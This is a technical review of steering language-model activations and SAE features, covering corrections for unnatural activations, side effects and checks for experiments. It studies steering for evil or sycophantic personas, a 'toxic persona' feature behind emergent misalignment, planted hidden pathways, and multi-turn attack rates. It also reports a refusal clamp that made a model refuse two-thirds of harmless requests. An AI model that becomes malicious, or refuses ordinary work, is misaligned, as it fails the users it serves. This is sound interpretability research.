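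The noise blurs the details of the edited activation, and the denoiser fills in typical ones. A larger t lets the prior correct the activation more but destroys more of its content.

The earlier example of two correlated features shows both effects. When natural activations have a bell-shaped distribution, exact denoising follows a simple formula. Along a direction in which they have standard deviation σ, the average share of an edit that survives is

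(1 − t)σ / √((1 − t)²σ² + t²).

The two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Their standard deviation is therefore 1.38 along the diagonal where they rise together and 0.32 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. At t = 0.5, denoising keeps 81% of an edit along the first diagonal and 30% along the second. Clamping the first feature to 3 while the second stays at 0 moves the point equally far along both diagonals. After denoising, the first feature averages 1.67 and the second 0.76.

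The correction partly restores the missing companion feature and reduces the Mahalanobis distance from 6.9 to 2.4, but it also undoes 44% of the clamp. Clamping the first feature to 1.67 without any correction would have given a distance of 3.8, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from weakening the edit. A fair test therefore has to compare corrected and uncorrected steering when their outputs express the concept equally strongly or are equally fluent.

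### Steering with and without the correction

Luo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 500 random SAE features for the larger Llama. They added each feature's direction at ten strengths, from 0.2 to 2 times the average activation norm, and the model answered five instructions per feature. A language model then rated the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the feature's published description.

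Plotting the two ratings against each other gives one curve for ordinary steering and another for corrected steering. At the same fluency, corrected steering produces more of the concept. The correction therefore does more than weaken the edits, which would only move points along the ordinary curve. Luo and colleagues conclude that unnatural activations cause some of the failures of SAE steering, in addition to the mismatch between what a feature detects and what it does.

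The correction also helped with ordinary steering vectors. In the chat version of the larger Llama, it raised scores for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas at equal fluency, although the prior was trained on the base model's activations. In a sentiment task, the model had to continue a neutral opening in a positive tone. After the words "as a young child", ordinary steering at 1.2 times the average norm made the model write repeatedly that it had been a very good student. Corrected steering at 1.6 times the norm received the same fluency score but produced a varied sentence about a fascinating story.

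The correction only partly restored fluency. In the matched examples for SAE features, the fluency score out of 2 was 0.56 without the correction and 0.65 with it. For the evil persona, the score was 34 out of 100 in both cases. In one example, the feature represented proper nouns and dates, and the prompt asked for the solution of a cubic equation. Ordinary steering produced a long list of multiple-choice options, while corrected steering produced an invented history of the equation with dates, which matches the feature better but still doesn't answer the question.

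The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. It also improved with the amount of computation C used to train the prior. The prior's loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169),

so each 60-fold increase in computation halved the gap to the floor of 0.52. Concept and fluency scores in the sentiment task both rose as the loss fell. Every prior applied the same noise and the same number of steps, so the benefit must depend on how well the prior has learned the distribution. Part of the trend may only mean that a worse prior does more damage of its own.

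### Why the corrected text is better

Most of these scores come from a language model, which might rate the corrected text higher for superficial reasons. Luo and colleagues repeated the sentiment test in the larger Llama with 1,000 openings and without a judge model. They used a classifier to rate sentiment and the unsteered model's probabilities to measure fluency. The correction again gave a better trade-off for both positive and negative sentiment. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so this measure probably makes ordinary steering look better than it is, and the real advantage of the correction may be larger.

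Human ratings give some further reason to trust language-model judges. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 23 people rated 296 steered answers, and their ranking of the steering methods matched the judge's. None of those answers came from Luo and colleagues' method.

It is harder to tell which problem the prior repairs. A steered activation may have left a curved region, lack the features that usually accompany the steered one, or extend too far in one direction, and a good prior should reduce all three problems at once. The prior has also learned how long natural activations are, so it may improve the text by undoing the dilution that a very long steering vector causes. That would fit the larger gains for longer vectors.

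Luo and colleagues don't report two controls that would help separate these causes. One is to restore each activation's norm without denoising it, which Aparin and Gaintseva found insufficient in their own tests. The other is to denoise with a Gaussian distribution that has the same means and covariances as natural activations. This correction is linear, as in the two-feature example, so it can supply companion features but contains no information about curvature. If it worked as well as the diffusion model, curvature would probably matter little.

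Their prior also processes each token separately, without using the surrounding text. It can turn an impossible activation into one that is common in travel writing, even if the text is a recipe. It also can't detect a loop, because each token in a repeated phrase can have a natural activation. Luo and colleagues list as limitations that the prior treats tokens separately and isn't conditioned on the original activation.

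Steered text can improve even when the activations aren't corrected. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* filters the steering vector instead. It starts with the average activation for the target concept minus the average across all concepts, then keeps only the part in directions where the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. On AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 9B, this scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary difference in means and 1.03 for prompting.

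In a further test, about 90% of the training examples came from one group of topics. The uncleaned vector's score fell by 46%, and the cleaned vector's fell by 12%. Some of the damage from steering therefore comes from irrelevant content in the vector. This is still consistent with the off-distribution explanation, because a cleaner vector probably also needs a smaller edit for the same effect. As a remedy, cleaning the vector takes less compute than training a diffusion model.

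### The same correction in protein models

*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) is the closest work to a replication. Hinjos and Urcelay trained priors on ESM-2, a family of models that treat proteins as text and amino acids as tokens. They steered the smallest model towards or away from three chemical properties, including hydrophobicity (the tendency to repel water). In each of 30 rounds, they masked 10% of a protein's amino acids, pushed the activations at those positions, and had the model predict the missing amino acids.

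In this experiment, steering changed only the direction of each activation and kept its norm fixed. Even so, the prior's loss on steered activations rose from 0.87 to 1.74 at the highest steering strength, a sign that they had become less typical. One pass of the correction brought the loss down to 0.94. This result is weaker than it looks, because the network that made the correction was also used to compute the loss.

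In this experiment, the correction made steering more effective. At about a quarter of the average norm, the difference in hydrophobicity between proteins steered up and proteins steered down was 0.08 without the correction and 1.58 with it. Shrinkage like that in the two-feature example can't explain this. Perhaps the later layers respond more to a change when the rest of the activation looks natural.

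Even without steering, the correction also raised hydrophobicity by 1.77 standard deviations relative to uncorrected resampling, whether the starting proteins were high or low in it. The correction moves activations towards whatever the prior treats as typical. Comparing proteins steered up with proteins steered down removes this bias. Luo and colleagues don't list a steering strength of zero for their language experiments, so a similar drift there could have affected their concept scores.

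Hinjos and Urcelay also clamped SAE features with the standard procedure. The table shows how much of the resulting proteins formed helices or strands, two common structures. A clamp of 1 is about the highest value a feature reaches naturally.

| Clamp | Helix, uncorrected | Helix, corrected | Strand, uncorrected | Strand, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 77% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 78% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
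| 5 | 72% | 75% | 11.0% | 6.0% |

For helices, the correction produced nearly all of the effect without any clamping. For strands, it removed almost half of the strongest clamp's effect. Clamping a third feature, for a structure called a zinc finger, never produced a complete zinc finger, with or without the correction. The equal-fluency result for 500 features in Llama therefore doesn't guarantee that the correction preserves a particular clamp's intended effect.

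The protein experiments couldn't show whether the correction restores quality, the counterpart of fluency in text. The rewriting procedure alone lowered the proteins' predicted ability to fold by 27% to 55%, and adding steering or the correction made little further difference. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins through the model again, the activations from corrected steering were no more typical than those from ordinary steering. A natural activation at one layer therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a natural output. This failure may not carry over to chat models, which write one token after another instead of repeatedly rewriting their text.

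### Keeping edits natural from the start

A prior can also make the edit itself. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar network that also receives a written description, such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, the network moves it part of the way towards noise using a description of the current behaviour, then back using a description of the desired one. This method doesn't use a steering vector, so there is no straight-line edit to repair. On a persona benchmark, it outscored the other steering methods in three chat models, but the comparison didn't include Luo and colleagues' correction.

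Grant and colleagues build naturalness into the search for directions. Their *counterfactual latent loss* applies to the swaps in distributed alignment search. For each swap, they take natural activations that already have the intended combination of values and average them to get a target h*. The loss for an edited activation ĥ is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*).

The loss term is low when the edited activation is close to the target and points in the same direction. Adding a small multiple of this term to the usual training objective brought edited activations in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

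A version restricted to the relevant dimensions produced the earlier result on artificial data, where the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007. To test whether this is useful in practice, Grant and colleagues learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another group with different spacing. Directions trained with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance. The runs used three training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of this relationship.

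The loss needs examples labelled with the intended values, which researchers clamping an arbitrary SAE feature rarely have. Its target is an average of natural activations, which can itself be unnatural, just as the average of points spread around a circle can lie at the centre rather than on the circle. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

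SAE features can themselves provide a measure of naturalness. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, records how often each feature is active in a dataset. If feature i is active with probability p in one dataset and q in another, its contribution to the difference between them is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*

jᵢ = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). A feature that is active 10% of the time in one dataset and 50% in the other adds 0.15 bits, out of a possible 1. The total divergence is the sum over all features.

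Morise estimates how a small push would change these probabilities and builds a steering vector from the features that bring them closest to those of a target dataset. It rejects features that would move the probabilities too far from those of more general text. Unlike a clamp on one feature, the resulting vector can raise a group of related features together.

In tests on Gemma 2 9B, the goal was to make the model ask one of seven types of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Steering at layer 31 produced the intended type about 95% of the time on average, compared with 88% for another SAE method and 82% for prompting. Morise reports the best of many settings for each steering method, which favours them over prompting. Fluency still fell at high steering strength, and a stricter limit on departures from general text didn't always prevent this.

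The divergence can also show overshoot inside the model. Morise pushed one token's activation at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B towards questions about implementation and measured the divergence from real examples at that layer and four later ones. As the strength increased, the divergence fell and then rose, reaching its minimum at a similar strength in all five layers. An experimenter could use that minimum to choose a strength before reading any generated text.

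But the measure records only whether a feature is active, so it can't distinguish a feature at its normal value from the same feature at ten times its maximum. It also treats each feature separately, so if two features are each active half the time, the result is the same whether they are always active together or never. The measure can therefore miss extreme values and unnatural combinations, the two departures we would expect from strong clamps, given Templeton and colleagues' account.

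## How far feature steering can be relied on

People steer models either to control them or to learn what a feature means, and an edit can work for one purpose but fail for the other. An edit meant for control has to work on new prompts and leave the model's other abilities alone, while one meant to explain a feature has to show what that feature does in ordinary text.

### More refusals, fewer right answers

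O'Brien and colleagues ran an early test of steering as a means of control in their 2024 study of refusal. They asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, of which there were fewer than 100. They then clamped candidate features to 12 on 250 test questions and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently.

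The table compares two clamp values with no steering and with a written instruction to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
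| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

At the higher clamp, the model refused nearly all harmful requests but also two-thirds of harmless ones. Its MMLU score fell most of the way to 25%, the score expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was trying to answer the questions and getting them wrong.

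Amplifying a feature for philosophy could lower benchmark scores even more than amplifying one for refusal, and in one answer the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but cut the GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

O'Brien and colleagues added the reconstruction error back in their main experiments, so poor reconstruction can't explain the losses. They don't try to identify the cause, which could be dilution, overlapping features or unnatural activations. They note that the steered model stayed coherent overall despite the losses, so fluent text is weak evidence that a clamp has done no harm. One remedy they suggest is to steer only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as possibly harmful, which would leave the model unsteered on ordinary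 questions.

### Moderate strength and off-target effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported milder damage at moderate strengths. It covered 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The post cites *Scaling Monosemanticity* for its method, so the factors are probably multiples of each feature's observed maximum. If so, the Golden Gate clamp was at twice the upper limit of the −5 to 5 range.

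Steering features within the range of −5 to 5 still had off-target effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself raised it by only 3.9%.

These side effects may not be caused by unnatural activations. If people who oppose abortion also tend to oppose immigration in the model's training text, a natural activation that expressed the first view would favour the second too. A small comparison by Anthropic supports this reading, because prompts on the same two topics were about as specific in their effects as steering. Prompted activations are natural by definition, so at least some off-target effects would remain even if steering kept activations within their natural distribution.

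One encouraging result was that amplifying either a feature for neutrality or one for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested. Amplifying the multiple-perspectives feature did so without reducing accuracy on the bias benchmark.

Anthropic acknowledged that adding a direction may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. It proposed instead multiplying features that are already active, which would at least avoid introducing a feature where it doesn't fit the text.

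Both studies are from 2024 and cover few features. Later work raised AxBench scores by choosing features based on their effects, but those scores don't measure whether a model has become worse at arithmetic.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If some features have fewer side effects than others, an experimenter would like to find them without steering with each one. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried this with 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the last token of many texts and measured two things:

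- *Stability* is the average cosine, ignoring its sign, between the change in next-token scores on one text and the average change over all texts. It is 1 if the push always moves the output along the same line.
- *Collateral* is the number of features at a later layer that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the output.

Duan then predicted both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how much a direction overlaps with others, which features are active alongside it, and how strongly it promotes particular tokens. In all four models, these predictions were more accurate than predictions based only on how often the feature is active. Finally, Duan picked 25 to 32 features predicted to steer cleanly and the same number predicted not to, and steered with both groups on new texts.

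| Model | Stability, clean features | Stability, messy features | Collateral, clean features | Collateral, messy features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences in stability for Gemma and Llama, and in collateral for Pythia, could be due to chance. The clean features did better on both measures only in GPT-2.

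The best predictor also varied between models. In GPT-2, features with more crowded directions disturbed more of the later features (a rank correlation of 0.47). Khan and colleagues found that crowded features need smaller pushes, but they did not measure this disturbance. In Llama, the best predictor was how strongly a feature acts on the next-token scores directly. Anyone using the method would therefore have to refit it for each model and SAE, which requires first steering with a few hundred features.

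The low stability in the two larger models is perhaps the more important result. Even for the features predicted to be clean, the cosine was only about 0.2, so the same push changed the output in quite different ways on different texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also found that the effects of a single feature usually spanned several output directions. For operations such as copying a word from the prompt, the direction changed with the prompt, so a fixed vector is unlikely to control them.

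Duan's pushes were also tiny, with a multiplier of 1. If the directions had length one and the activations were about as long as those Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured, the push was about 0.1% of the activation's length in Gemma and 3% in Llama. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral had already faded at a multiplier of 2. The results are therefore little evidence of whether screening would help with strong clamps.

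### Choosing a strength

The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. A 2025 attempt to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used a layer 15 feature whose highest observed activation was 4.77. Steering worked best at about twice that maximum, or about half the typical activation norm. Much weaker steering had no visible effect, and strengths above 20 units nearly always produced gibberish.

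Even within this range, no single strength worked for every prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower clearly at 11 but not at 8.

The result also shows why multiples of a feature's maximum activation transfer poorly between models. Ten times the maximum, the setting used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, would be about 48 units here. Activations at this layer had a norm of roughly 15, so adding a perpendicular vector of length 48 would leave the original component at only 30% of its former size after rescaling. The same multiple may have worked in Claude 3 Sonnet because its activations had larger norms relative to its feature values.

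Clamping worked better than adding in this experiment, whereas Wu and colleagues found the opposite on AxBench. The two methods differ most at moderate strengths. When a feature is already at its maximum, adding twice the maximum raises it to three times the maximum, while clamping it at twice the maximum keeps it there. Clamping might therefore prevent overshoot once the model has begun to write about the tower. But clamping made the tower appear more often without improving fluency, which is not the effect expected from less overshoot. The model, the SAE and the concepts all differed from those in AxBench, so the results may disagree for reasons unrelated to clamping.

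Pushing eight Eiffel Tower features at four layers worked barely better than pushing one. This only weakly tests Templeton and colleagues' suspicion about missing companion features, because all eight features represented the tower itself. The experiment did not push features for Paris or tourism, which would normally accompany them.

A team at OpenAI used a more systematic procedure. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why training GPT-4o on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had an SAE with 2.1 million features, and they chose strengths as follows:

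1. Find the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most after the bad training.
2. Steer the original model with each one at 0.4 times the typical activation norm.
3. Keep the 40 features that produced the most malicious answers, and try each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.
4. For each feature, use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.

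The cap makes features comparable, since each acts as strongly as it can for the same visible damage. The starting value of 0.4 is close to the best setting for the Eiffel Tower. Pushes of this relative size dilute the original content only slightly, which may be why two quite different models tolerated them. But the cap limits only the loss of coherence, and Phi-3 Mini stayed coherent while its benchmark scores collapsed.

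Strength can also change during an answer. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that a constant push along a reasoning feature in Gemma 2 2B could make the model write "Since" over and over. Xie instead let the strength fall with each new token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ,

where t counts generated tokens from zero, and ω and k set how fast the strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, it goes from 400 to 119 on the second token, 50 on the third and about 3 on the ninth. Xie also restored each activation's original norm.

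With this schedule, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 22.4% to 52.2%. Adding the word "to" to the prompt gave 51.6%, and eight worked examples gave 69.7%. The steering probably works much as the added word does, by starting the answer in a useful way. After that, the edit hardly touches the model's activations. This kind of steering suits tasks where the opening determines what follows, but it might not sustain a tone or a topic over a long answer.

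### What a steering demonstration can prove

Suppose clamping one feature makes a model talk about a bridge. The experiment shows that adding this direction, at this strength and on these prompts, is enough to produce talk of bridges, but not that the model uses the feature when it writes about bridges without the clamp. If the edited activation never occurs naturally, the experiment shows how the later layers respond to an artificial state.

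*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful steering vector as a control handle. Calling it the model's representation of a concept is a stronger claim, because the vector may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut. To support that claim, a researcher could show that the vector works on new kinds of text, affects little else, and combines properly with the model's other computations. Shih and colleagues ran a test of this last kind in their puzzle experiment, in which the model applied the next move to an edited state.

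Joshi and colleagues also distinguish showing that a component is sufficient for a behaviour from showing that it is necessary. The obvious way to test necessity is to remove the feature by setting it to zero, which usually disturbs the activations less than a strong clamp because most features are already at zero on most tokens. But *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chat model's assistant character, reports that removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour known to depend on it, because other features carried the same information. The researchers instead steered in both directions, while acknowledging that steering takes the model off its distribution and that their choice of strength was a convention. Removal can therefore miss a feature's real role in a behaviour. Steering is more likely to detect that role, but it can also suggest one the feature doesn't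 have.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a way to measure how often edits succeed by a route the model never uses. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on choosing between singular and plural verbs, or between "he" and "she". They planted hidden pathways in the models that were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an edit pushed later activations beyond their usual range. They could then turn a pathway off to tell whether an edit had depended on it.

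Distance to the nearest natural activation was a poor way to identify successes that depended on a planted pathway, scoring between 0.20 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task it scored below 0.5 for every model, so edits that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. This may be because it took a smaller push to activate a planted pathway than to genuinely change the answer. The practical test that Grant and colleagues proposed, which adds the off-distribution part of an edit to other activations, gave inconsistent results, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87.

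Liu and Chen did better by looking at the later layers. They repeated each edit while holding every later feedforward neuron within the range it has when the model naturally gives the same answer. If the answer then lost much of its lead over the alternative, the edit had relied on unusual activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway drove single neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

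They then applied the same test to models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful ordinary edits, including mean-difference edits with multipliers of up to 5, depended on out-of-range activity. This suggests that hidden pathways are rarer than a constructed circuit might imply. The result is less reassuring for clamps, because none of the edits clamped an SAE feature and the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual.

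Searching for an effective direction raises the risk that steering works through an unnatural pathway. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the pronoun in a model with pathways of the more visible kind, between 81% and 100% of the direction's successes relied on those pathways. Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output is a much milder search, but it can also select features that produce the right answer through an unnatural pathway. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends weakening a claim about a feature if its effect doesn't run through a natural pathway, even when the feature's label and effect both look right.

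The evidence for OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is stronger than most because it doesn't come from steering alone. The feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responded to prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Its activation separated such prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.96. Its activation also rose in the badly trained models without any steering, and steering against it made their answers less malicious. Because the activation was already too high in these models, steering by the right amount can bring it back towards normal.

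### Checks for a steering experiment

The studies above, and those on the size and direction of edits, suggest five checks.

1. Report the strength both as a multiple of the feature's observed maximum and as a share of the typical activation norm at that layer. Say which tokens the edit affects and whether it adds the reconstruction error back. Without this, nobody can tell whether a clamp at 10 in one model is gentler than a clamp at 2.5 in another.

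2. Measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones, after subtracting the average activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows why the subtraction matters. In Google's Gemma 3, edited activations had cosines above 0.99 with the originals, and the paper concludes that they stayed within the natural range. But 90% of natural pairs at the same positions had cosines between 0.997 and 1.000, so 0.99 would be unusually low. Such high cosines also mean that the activations share one very large component, which hides differences in the rest. If the shared part has length 100 and the part that varies has length 5, a perpendicular edit as long as the whole varying part still gives a cosine of 0.999.

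3. Repeat the experiment with random directions, matched for the norm and angle of the edited activations, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did. If they have the same effect, it comes from the size of the edit and reveals nothing about the feature. Other features from the same SAE make a harder comparison, since later layers seem to respond more sharply to feature directions than to random ones.

4. Vary the context. Include texts where the feature is naturally active and texts where it isn't, and report how often steering backfired as well as the average effect. An average can hide many failures, as Braun's results showed.

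5. Test abilities that have nothing to do with the feature, and compare the result with a written instruction asking for the same behaviour. In Phi-3 Mini, the instruction stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks than the stronger clamp did, and it left the mathematics score intact.
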